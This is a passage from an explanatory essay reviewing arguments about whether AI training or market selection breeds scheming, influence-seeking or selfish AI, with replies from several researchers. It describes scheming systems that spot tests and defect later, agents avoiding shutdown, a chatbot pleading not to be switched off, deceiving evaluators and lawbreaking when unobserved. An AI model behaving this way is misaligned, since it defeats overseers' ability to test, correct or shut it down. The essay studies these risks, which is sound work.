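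Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument altogether. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail at ordinary tasks, such as labeling photographs. Vastly more settings of a network's parameters would label the training photographs correctly and mislabel new ones than would label both correctly. If we reasoned by counting, we would expect a trained network to have merely memorized its examples, but trained networks usually label new photographs well.

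Belrose and Pope also object that counting relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we know of no reason to prefer one. The results then depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. Half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters if all lengths are equally likely, but only one in eight do if all volumes are equally likely. Goals pose the same problem because there is no agreed way to decide what counts as one goal rather than two. They also doubt that an AI has a basic inner goal separate from its behavior, and without one there would be nothing to count.

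Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to a creationist one. A creationist counts the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, notes that almost none of them work, and concludes that nature could never have found a working one at random. This ignores that evolution doesn't search at random. Anyone who argues from selection should take this comparison seriously, since Christiano's argument begins with the claim that training keeps policies that score well. Counting can only help predict which policy training will produce among those that score equally well, and even then we have to weight each policy by how easily training reaches it.

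Defenders of the counting argument can reasonably reply that networks avoid memorization partly because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it. Someone without those methods would have been right to expect trouble, and nobody has yet found equally reliable methods for preventing scheming. However, this reply means that the count reflects our ignorance, so it should carry less weight as we learn how training works. Another response to Belrose and Pope concedes that the strict version of the argument, in which every goal is equally likely, is a really bad model. It treats the looser version, that there are many ways to become a schemer, as only weak evidence.

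It is also uncertain how many goals favor seeking influence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, but notes that in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others, so the thesis is of little use for predicting what an agent will do. It is more useful when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but most training tasks offer no such opportunity.

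### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) turns a version of the counting argument into a theorem. It defines the training-compatible goal set as the goals for which the trained agent's behavior in training is optimal. This set can contain more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

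In the theorem, the agent faces a situation that never came up in training. One action shuts it down, and the other actions keep it running. The agent's goal may assign any values to these new outcomes, because training never tested them.

Suppose the agent can either shut down or stay forever in one of three rooms. Its goal gives a reward of 10 once for shutting down, or a reward of 4, 2 or 1 at every step, depending on the room. If each step counts half as much as the one before, staying in a room is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times that room's reward. The best room is therefore worth 8, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 10 with any room's reward, that room becomes worth 20 and the agent stays on.

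Each of the three possible swaps produces a different goal that fits the training record just as well. At least three compatible goals therefore favor staying on for every one that favors shutdown, so they make up at least three-quarters of the total. With n rooms, this minimum is n/(n + 1), or about 99% for a hundred rooms. The more the agent values later steps, the more places qualify as such rooms.

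The method of swapping rewards comes from Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its settings can easily redirect it from one set of options to another. When there are more ways to redirect it toward staying active than toward shutting down, most settings lead it to stay active. This holds for many kinds of decision-maker, including some that don't choose the best option.

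Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives considerable weight to the future. In the new situation, they assume the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

Belrose and Pope's criticism applies directly to the assumption that the goal is chosen at random, because this treats all compatible goals as equally likely. The ban on negative rewards matters too, since an agent that expected endless losses might prefer to shut down. The final assumption leaves developers an obvious countermeasure, which is to train the agent on realistic shutdown decisions. That would constrain the values of the states involved in those decisions, although the agent might still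 encounter other states whose values were unconstrained.

The theorem also covers less than its title might suggest. The agent only has to choose some other action to avoid shutdown. Nobody is trying to switch it off, so it doesn't resist anyone, and it needn't gain money, allies or control. The theorem doesn't show that the agent did well in training because it wanted influence later. It does show that good training results can leave open how an agent will behave when someone offers it a shutdown button, but not how often real training produces an agent that refuses.

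### Gradual learning and the cost of influence-seeking

Christiano gave a reason for reassurance that the counting argument leaves out, which is that training gradually modifies policies that already work. Early policies may be too simple to work out that scoring well leads to influence, so training might produce a system that roughly does the right thing before influence-seeking policies become sophisticated enough to score well.

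The mixture model supports this to some extent. A straightforward policy that is already common would increase its lead over an influence-seeking one with the same score. Today's language models are also first trained on a great deal of human writing, which could make ordinary helpfulness an easy motive to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris think this early training still substantially shapes the models' behavior, but they expect imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. They also discuss the possibility that early lessons last, so that a system caught cheating a few times may never try a subtler trick that would have worked.

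Christiano thought that training could still produce influence-seeking even if systems learn gradually. A system would eventually be sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking, and its understanding of the intended goal might still be imperfect. Making it slightly more influence-seeking could then raise its score as much as making that understanding slightly more accurate. Gradual learning therefore helps most if the system comes to understand the goal accurately before it becomes good at strategy, and it helps less if flawed tests keep rewarding departures from the goal.

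Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking may also require extra computation. A policy that schemes has to work out what developers want, whether they are watching and when to stop cooperating, as well as do the task. If developers penalize long reasoning and this extra thinking lowers the score by 2%, influence-seeking declines as in the bottom row of the table. Without such a penalty, the score may fall by less. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word regardless of the content, though scheming could still use up some of the network's capacity or interfere with the task.

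Training could select against schemers more because of their mistakes than because of the extra thinking that scheming requires. Developers may test a system by giving it a fake opportunity to misbehave. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer which can't tell fake opportunities from real ones may act too early, and training will then weaken whatever made it do so. Geodesic makes a similar point about systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals. If a scheming motive occasionally leads the system to defect, a sincere motive predicts good behavior more reliably and could come to dominate even from a much smaller starting share.

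Both disadvantages of scheming could shrink with practice and ability. Instead of reconsidering its whole plan before every programming task, a schemer could do tasks well out of habit and think about power only when something unusual happened. A more capable system should also be better at recognizing traps. The objection based on these disadvantages is therefore strongest for systems that are just becoming able to scheme. However, a schemer would minimize the disadvantages by doing almost no scheming during training, and it may then lose the ability or the motive altogether.

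### Score-seeking as a rival outcome

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how deceptive alignment could reinforce itself. A system that behaves well only while it expects people to penalize misbehavior still earns a high reward, which strengthens the goal that motivated its good behavior.

This explains how training could keep an influence-seeking goal, but reinforcement strengthens everything that contributed to the rewarded action. In an influence-seeking system, that includes the desire for influence, the belief that a high score will bring it, and the skill of getting a high score. The skill helps in every training task, while the reasoning that connects it to later influence may never change what the system does.

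In *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in 2026, Mallen argues that this unused reasoning might gradually disappear. A system that first sought a high score as a means to something else could end up seeking it for its own sake. Training might also produce a score-seeker from the start, since wanting a high score for itself is simpler than wanting it as a means to a distant goal. Mallen compares this distinction to the one AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra drew between sycophants and schemers.

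Score-seeking is therefore the main rival to Christiano's prediction. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a third kind of system that could score as well as possible, a patchwork of narrow habits and motives that each work for one kind of task. Such a system might hardcode answers to faulty tests and flatter human raters without having any general aim. It could be faster than a system that reasons about its score, but it would do worse on tasks for which it had no habit.

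*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when score-seeking, or explicit reasoning about reward, would displace such local habits. In the model, practice at one task carries over to similar tasks, so reasoning about how a grader awards points could improve through practice on many tasks, while a habit that suits only one task gets less practice. Score-seeking displaced the habits once training was varied enough, even when it started very rare, provided that it gave better results on average and carried over at least as well as they did. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share raised the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

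The model's author warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task through habit doesn't help the system when it reasons about reward, though in reality the system would use the same programming skill in both cases. A commenter noted that the model also leaves out any disadvantage of reasoning about reward. If that reasoning only supplements skills the system already needs, improving those skills may raise the score more. The result is still a hypothesis, and the author proposes experiments to test it. It could apply to influence-seeking too, but only if seeking influence improves the score across enough tasks.

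A score-seeker should be easier to detect than an influence-seeker, though it could still be dangerous, as in Christiano's reward-hacking route to takeover. In Mallen's "honest test", developers truthfully offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A score-seeker should accept, because it cares only about its current reward, while an influence-seeker should refuse, because accepting would lead developers to retrain it or choose another system. Mallen uses "influence-seeker" for a system that wants to keep shaping the AI's behavior in deployment, and "schemer" for one that wants this for the sake of a long-term goal. Christiano's use of "influence-seeker" covers both, and both have a reason to refuse the offer.

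Honest tests could therefore give influence-seekers an advantage over score-seekers that they don't get from the training score alone. If developers retrain or discard every system that accepts the offer, they remove the score-seekers they can see and may leave behind systems that are better at avoiding notice. Mallen worries that competition would tempt companies to keep training until the warning signs disappeared. The advantage depends on how developers respond, because they could also treat the result as evidence that their training method is faulty and change it. The tests don't always work, either. A score-seeker may not believe the offer, and training against the test may teach it to be suspicious.

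Motives could also change after training. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen says that his earlier account left out how AI systems might reconsider their own aims, and that this could be the main source of their motives. He also expects a kind of cultural evolution once systems can remember more and communicate better. Aims might then spread between systems through shared notes or memory, including aims that training never rewarded.

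## How does Hendrycks argue that natural selection favors selfish AI?

Hendrycks' argument starts with a population of AI systems in use at once, whereas Christiano's starts inside a training run. Companies, armies and eventually other AI systems copy, modify and replace the systems in this population. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent on one system to the development of a single organism, and compares the choices of developers, customers and regulators, who use some systems and ban others, to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Hendrycks' argument is mostly about those choices, so it could hold even if no training run ever produced a schemer.

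Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to make AI safe. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and produces altruism only in special circumstances that AI development lacks. From these premises, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may still build altruistic systems, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

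To show what could prevent selection for selfish AI, Hendrycks imagines a company called OpenMind that discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI. It sells the result so cheaply that nobody develops a rival, so its careful researchers decide what nearly all AI is like. He thinks this scenario is highly improbable. His argument depends on there being several developers with different systems and strong reasons to beat one another.

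Hendrycks's evidence that competition already overrides safety comes partly from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which large neural networks learn their own methods from data, because it was more versatile and performed better, even though they lost much of their ability to explain what their systems do. This history shows that developers will give up a safety property for performance, but not that they will accept systems that work against them, since a chess program can be impossible to understand and may still be just as obedient.

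Hendrycks also gives a hypothetical example from war. Military leaders think that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but they are certain to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They may rationally accept the risk, even though both sides would be safer if neither took it.

### Selfishness without intent

For Hendrycks, an agent behaves selfishly when it spreads its own information, often at the expense of others. This information is genes in animals, and in an AI system it could be code, parameters or a way of behaving that other systems imitate. An animal can behave selfishly in this sense without knowing anything about genes. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. Male lions often kill cubs fathered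 by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner.

His AI examples work the same way. A chatbot that pleads with people not to turn it off is more likely to survive, whether or not it feels anything. An AI manager might lay off thousands of workers simply because that is efficient.

Hendrycks also applies the word "selfish" to some behavior that looks like self-sacrifice. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic if we consider the bee alone. But the bee shares genes with the queen and its siblings, so its death helps its own information spread, and from that point of view Hendrycks calls the bee selfish. He likewise calls AI systems selfish if they are generous to one another but not to people.

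This broad definition lets the argument cover systems that don't plan, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds, since accounting software that puts bookkeepers out of work could count as selfish. Later restatements define the term differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks' paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more capable but less understandable successor is selfish because it reduces human control. But if the successor replaces the first AI and inherits nothing from it, the first AI hasn't spread its own information.

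*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), Hendrycks' textbook, again argues from information. Its summary of the topic, *Evolutionary Pressures*, predicts that AI systems will by default become optimized for their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing, on the grounds that individual organisms can evolve to help their relatives but nothing similar happens at the level of information. At that level, though, the premise is close to a truism, since information spreads when its effects help it spread. A good recipe, for example, spreads because people enjoy the food. The claim that AI systems will spread at people's expense is the one that needs evidence.

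### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all of them.

The first is variation, which means that individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many different AI agents because an army, a company and a private user want different things. Groups of varied systems also tend to make more accurate predictions than a single system, and one fault is less likely to disable them all.

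The second condition is retention, which means that later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a system, train it further or have a new system learn from its behavior. Even when they train a system from scratch, they usually reuse designs and data that worked before. Retention doesn't require anything like biological reproduction, and it can hold even when systems change rapidly, as long as each version resembles the one before it.

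The third condition, differential fitness, means that some variants spread faster than others because people or other systems copy, imitate or keep them more. Hendrycks illustrates the conditions with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost users as it became slow and incompatible with new websites, while Chrome gained them. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's information spreads even through a competing browser.

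These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists languages, musical genres, political parties and car designs among the things that meet them, and he doesn't claim that all of these are dangerous. He points out that car designs aren't agents and that political parties can't exist without people. The danger from AI therefore depends on the further claims that AI systems will act as agents, compete with people and eventually no longer need them.

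In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a more exact version of the conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires a trait to correlate with leaving more information behind and to be part of the cause. This is close to Sober's idea of selection *for* a trait. If AI systems with weak constraints spread only because they happen to be cheaper, people are selecting for cheapness, and weak constraints spread as a side effect.

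### Never break the law, or never get caught

The main mechanism in Hendrycks' argument involves side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can, as well as things that are illegal, profitable and hard to detect. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it does better whenever it can do so without getting caught. The company that uses it grows, and other companies copy the agent.

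Suppose each agent does 100 jobs and earns $1 on each. On ten of the jobs, an illegal shortcut would double the earnings. The agent with the weak constraint takes the shortcut each time and earns $110, while the other earns $100. If companies copy agents in proportion to what they earn, they will copy that agent 1.1 times as often as the other.

Extra options can hurt an agent unless it always chooses well among them. If the lawbreaker gets caught once and pays a $20 fine, it ends up with $90 and falls behind. Following a strict rule can also be profitable, since a bank might pay more for an agent that wouldn't steal even when nobody was watching. Hendrycks accounts for fines by imagining agents that risk getting caught only when the profits are at least as large as the fines. But he doesn't estimate how often lawbreaking would be profitable, which will vary with the industry and the policing.

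Hendrycks suggests traits that different AI lineages might evolve independently, as many animal lineages evolved eyes. One is being useful, which is good for people, and another is merely appearing useful. People reward an AI for statements they believe are true, so a system that knows more than they do may learn to tell them what they expect to hear. A third trait is self-preservation. A company is more likely to keep an AI that is tightly integrated into its daily work than one that is simple to switch off. The last is power-seeking. An agent with more resources can serve its creator better and can also persuade or pressure people to keep using it.

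Hendrycks expects that people will find it hard to remove such traits by punishing them. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, yet both persist. Following the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he attributes this to people who act on these tendencies only when they can get away with it, and so avoid punishment and pass the tendencies on. An AI able to recognize a test could avoid punishment in the same way. This resembles Christiano's point about immune systems, except that the selfish behavior may be an inherited habit rather than part of a plan.

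### Kinship, reciprocity and groups

Evolution has also produced much altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms thought to explain such behavior and argues that none would protect people from advanced AI.

Under direct reciprocity, an animal helps another that is likely to return the favor. Under indirect reciprocity, helping earns it a good reputation, which leads others to help it. Hendrycks accepts that both could make AI systems cooperate with people as long as people have something to offer. He expects this period to end once AI is far more capable than we are. He notes that we seldom cooperate with ravens because we don't have strong reciprocal relationships with them.

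Kin selection favors helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton summarized it in a rule, under which selection favors helping when:

r × b > c

Here r is how closely the two individuals are related, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks reverses the condition, saying that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. The ratio should be smaller. His conclusion about people still holds, because if r between an AI system and a person is close to zero, even a large benefit to us won't justify much cost to the system. Two AI systems that share most of their code might have an r of 0.9, so selection would favor either one helping the other whenever the benefit was more than about 1.1 times the cost. Kin selection could therefore lead AI systems to favor one another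 over us.

Group selection can favor members who sacrifice for their group if groups with such members defeat others. But Hendrycks argues that a group of AI systems would have no reason to include people once people stopped contributing. Group selection also makes conflict between groups fiercer. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but treat other troops viciously.

He also considers the hope that smarter AI will be more moral. This hope depends on reason being able to discover moral truths, those truths being good for humans, and AI systems acting on them. He grants that all three could be true but thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on it.

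The reciprocity argument matters most for the near future, because AI systems still depend on people for chips, electricity and customers. Even if Hendrycks is right that this dependence will end, which systems people support until then may affect what AI systems are like when it does.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal justification for Lewontin's conditions, but he never writes it out. George Price introduced it in 1970, in a paper called *Selection and Covariance*. It tells us how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that we can write as:

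Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E[w × (z′ − z)] ÷ w̄

- z is an agent's value for the trait. Here it is 1 if the agent has weak constraints and 0 if it has strong ones.
- z̄ is the average of z, which in this case is the share of agents with weak constraints, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation.
- w is an agent's fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness.
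- z′ is the average value of the trait among an agent's copies, which may differ from the agent's own value.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait: the average of w × z, minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive when agents with the trait leave more copies than agents without it.
- E[…] means the average over all agents in the current generation.

The first term of the equation measures selection. The second measures any change in the trait between an agent and its copies.

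Suppose that 20% of agents have weak constraints and leave 1.1 copies each, while the rest leave one each. The average fitness is 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.02. The average of w × z is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, so the covariance is 0.22 − 1.02 × 0.2 = 0.016. Dividing by 1.02 gives about 0.016. If every copy is faithful, the second term is zero, and the share of agents with weak constraints rises from 20% to 21.6% in one generation.

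Now suppose developers correct one in ten copies of agents with weak constraints. For those agents, z′ is 0.9 instead of 1, so the second term is 0.2 × 1.1 × (−0.1) ÷ 1.02, or about −0.022. This loss is larger than the gain from selection, so their share falls to 19.4%.

Counting agents gives the same answer. Of 1,000 agents, the 200 with weak constraints leave 220 copies and the other 800 leave 800, so 220 of the 1,020 copies, or 21.6%, have weak constraints. If developers correct 22 of those 220, 198 of the 1,020, or 19.4%, still have weak constraints.

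| Copies corrected in each generation | Share after one generation | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | Approaches 100% |
| 8% | 19.8% | Settles at 12% |
| 10% | 19.4% | Approaches zero |

All three populations in the table meet Lewontin's conditions. Their agents vary, the copies mostly resemble the originals, and agents with weak constraints always leave more copies. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't determine whether weak constraints become more or less common. Hendrycks says that once the conditions hold, natural selection is assured and the only question is how intense it will be. But the outcome also depends on which traits selection favors and how people change those traits between versions. If customers valued strict constraints, more intense competition would make strict constraints spread faster.

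Without correction, agents with weak constraints would go from 20% to 99% of this population in about 63 generations. That would take decades if each generation lasted six months, but less than three days if each lasted an hour. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, which would leave people little time to find and correct bad copies.

The equation is true of any population, including one that is becoming more obedient, so it can't show that selfishness will win. But it can help researchers measure how a population's traits are changing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track traits that change during the later training of language models even though the reward doesn't explicitly target them. Even a reassuring measurement would not rule out serious harm. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out that lineages that serve human interests may tend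 to be fitter while a rare, harmful one still expands quickly enough to do serious damage.

### Fitness convergence and power

In his appendix, Hendrycks contrasts his view with earlier accounts of AI risk. As he describes them, those accounts compare a dangerous AI to an optimizer that pursues one objective to the extreme, whereas he compares it to an invasive species. They focus on a single AI inside the leading laboratory, while he is concerned with many AI systems acting in the world. They treat any misalignment as fatal, but he thinks some misalignment is inevitable and the danger is a matter of degree. He also replaces instrumental convergence with what he calls fitness convergence.

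In its mild form, fitness convergence means that different AI lineages evolve similar traits because those traits help them spread. No agent has to work out that the traits are useful. The mild form also gives Hendrycks a reason to doubt the paperclip story. An AI obsessed with paperclips would waste resources on them, so it probably wouldn't do well against rivals that spent theirs on competing.

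Hendrycks also makes a stronger claim, that the values of competing AI systems will converge on fitness itself. If some systems can edit their own code, they can edit what they value. He argues that a system which also cared about beauty or friendship would lose to one that cared only about spreading, so the influential systems would end up deliberately maximizing their fitness. This doesn't follow from natural selection alone. Animals have spread very successfully with drives such as hunger and fear, and few if any aim to maximize their number of descendants. Aiming at fitness directly would help an AI only if its predictions about what would make it spread guided it better than simpler drives would.

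Hendrycks also concedes that selfishness, in his sense, does not entail power-seeking, collusion or even self-preservation. In his lecture slides, he writes, "An individual agent will not necessarily shore up power." An agent that hoards power may fail where one that gives up some of its resources to create similar agents succeeds. The second agent might make the others slightly different from itself, so that an enemy couldn't exploit the same weakness in all of them, and might then sacrifice itself to save them. Hendrycks also notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where there are no predators.

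This is in tension with his claim elsewhere in the paper that AI agents will be more successful if they become power-seeking. The claims are consistent if he means that power-seeking often helps but sometimes doesn't. A lineage could also gain control of a lot of computing power even if none of its members sought power for themselves. In that case, people who tested each agent for power-seeking could find nothing wrong and still lose control to the lineage as a whole. Hendrycks' argument therefore better supports the prediction that some AI lineages will become influential than the prediction that individual agents will seek influence.

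### Cowen's objection and later models

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper in a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He complained that the paper had no model. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, so he couldn't see why Hendrycks had not used one before drawing such an extreme conclusion. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

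Cowen wanted any model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. For example, they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most employers don't look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted models to include people's ability to use principal-agent contracts, which Hanson thought would limit the harm from clever agents. If an AI does no useful work under such a contract, people can stop investing in it, and this affects which systems spread.

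Hendrycks discusses people's choices but argues that competition largely dictates them, so he sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. His paper doesn't settle the factual question of whether customers want ruthless agents.

Several researchers have since built formal models or simulations. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets, which determines its fitness. Harris finds that fitness need not rise over time, because a successful system may design unsuccessful descendants. But fitness does approach the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of near-copies of itself.

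Harris then asks what happens if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness. Suppose one system scores 8 for real ability and gains nothing from deception, while another scores 7 for ability and gains 3 from deception. The second gets more computing power because its total is 10 rather than 8. A third with 8 for ability and 3 for deception would do better still, so selection favors both qualities. Harris suggests allocating resources according to objective tests instead of human judgment. This would help only as far as the tests are sound, since a policy can exploit faulty ones. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its systems can't adapt to how people behave.

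*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to what Cowen asked for. In its model, an AI system can put all its resources into copying itself, or it can use a fraction c of them to provide a service to people. People may reward systems in normal times and help restore them after failures that strike a whole lineage at once. They give this support to a helpful system with probability s and to an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.

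If s is one-half, people treat helpful and unhelpful AI systems alike, and selection eliminates helpfulness however much AI depends on people. Helpful systems may make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but unhelpful systems get the same support without the disadvantage of helping. AI's dependence on humans is therefore not enough to protect them.

If people can tell the difference and act on it, selection favors complete helpfulness whenever:

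(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

B is the reward as a fraction of what a system normally produces. Suppose that helping uses 5% of a system's resources, and that people reward 75% of helpful systems and 25% of unhelpful ones. Then 2s − 1 is 0.5, and a reward of 10% is enough. Lo and Zhao note that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. So selection can favor AI systems that help us even if they aren't our relatives, provided that we reward the right ones. This weakens Hendrycks' argument from kinship, at least while people still have rewards to give.

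Other results in the model support Hendrycks. Even without rewards, people's help after failures can sustain some helpfulness in AI systems, because it works as a kind of insurance. If a failure strikes in 2% of generations, helping puts a system at a 5% disadvantage and people never restore an unhelpful system, selection favors helpful behavior 40% of the time. But this figure falls to about 11% if AI systems can restore themselves 30% as well as people can, and to zero if they can do so about 41% as well. People may also stop choosing carefully which systems to support, since each person bears the burden of choosing while everyone shares the benefit.

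The model's outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of the failures. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for humanity to keep growing. Lo and Zhao chose the settings to illustrate the model, so this figure isn't a forecast.

Other researchers have used simulations. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), models pass on abstract beliefs to their successors with some random variation, and those that score well on benchmarks leave more descendants. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) uses real language models in a market designed to meet Lewontin's conditions.

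## Would human selection breed obedient AI instead?

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favors helpful AI as long as people reward the right systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think people are already doing something like this. Their paper *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) answers Hendrycks by comparing AI development to dog breeding. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that this is a reason to expect selfish AI. They set instrumental convergence aside and consider only whether selection would produce selfishness.

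### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them to different degrees. Peter Godfrey-Smith developed the idea of Darwinian spaces to describe these differences. A Darwinian space is a graph on which each point is a population and each axis measures one feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits, or how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck. The clearest cases of natural selection lie near one corner, where copying is accurate, variation is plentiful and small changes in a trait usually make small differences to success. Marginal cases lie further away. Empires, for example, compete and grow but don't have offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

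Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from that corner. The table lists four of the differences and adds dogs for comparison.

| | Wild animals | Pedigree dogs | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Source of inherited traits | Parents | Parents | Earlier versions and rival products |
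| Usual size of a change | Small | Small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating in the wild | Breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

Engineers can partly predict what a change will do. Aircraft improved through trial and error, but also because designers understood aerodynamics. Developers can also take one good idea from a rival without taking the rest of the product, so AI systems don't form a neatly branching family tree. When developers redesign a system completely, they skip the long series of intermediate versions through which natural selection usually works.

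These differences make it harder to predict the future of AI from the history of animals, but they don't make AI safe. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. The last row matters most for obedience. Dogs differ from wild animals only in that row, yet many breeds are far gentler than wolves. Boudry and Friederich likewise think who chooses among the variants matters more than where the variants come from.

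### A change of meaning

Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated when people control its reproduction, which is a common criterion, though biologists still argue about the definition (Spengler and Oliveira 2025). Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. This selection has made many dogs the opposite of selfish, even though dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do.

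Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument, which we can set out like this:

1. Any population that meets Lewontin's conditions undergoes natural selection.
2. AI systems meet those conditions.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
4. So AI systems will tend to become selfish.

Step 1 uses a broad meaning of natural selection that includes breeding, but step 3 is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits that succeed. The conclusion doesn't follow if we use either meaning throughout, because dogs are a counterexample to step 3 under the broad meaning, and Lewontin's conditions aren't enough to show that AI systems undergo natural selection in the narrow sense.

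This objection succeeds against the abstract argument and is consistent with the Price equation, which allows weak constraints to die out in a population that meets all three conditions. But it doesn't affect Hendrycks' example of an agent that breaks the law when it won't get caught. A company that copies this agent because it is profitable is selecting deliberately, and the agent may obey the company perfectly while harming everyone else.

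Boudry and Friederich similarly warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some breeders select dogs for viciousness, and dogs such as the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to their owners. An army that kept whichever AI weapons killed most effectively would be domesticating them too. In a popular version of the paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that even hostile governments don't want weapons that turn on their makers. That is surely true, but those governments would still need to be able to tell which weapons are loyal.

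The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". For Boudry and Friederich, an AI is selfish to the extent that its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, is an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks uses the word more loosely, without requiring intent. In his sense, we could call even a cocker spaniel's genes selfish, because people breed more spaniels when they like the floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich consider this misleading, since people's taste in dogs already explains the ears. But a system can put people out of work or make them dependent on it without having a survival instinct. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that markets will produce that instinct, but their case against AI spreading in ways that harm people is weaker.

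### Does competition make the choice?

Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, because he thinks competition largely dictates what people select. In the appendix to his paper, he writes that nearly all industrial AI development is natural selection by this standard. He adds that once people depend on a system, it may be too late to choose, and compares this to the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be more secure.

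The point about dependence is serious whatever we call the process, but the rest of the reply makes the problem of meaning worse. If every commercial choice counts as natural selection, aircraft and kettles evolve by natural selection too, and the history of animals no longer gives us reason to expect selfish products. Hendrycks would need to show that the most competitive AI systems are usually the selfish ones.

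Boudry and Friederich cite two competitive industries that became safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. An airline that cuts corners risks its reputation and may not survive an accident or attack. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power feared that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

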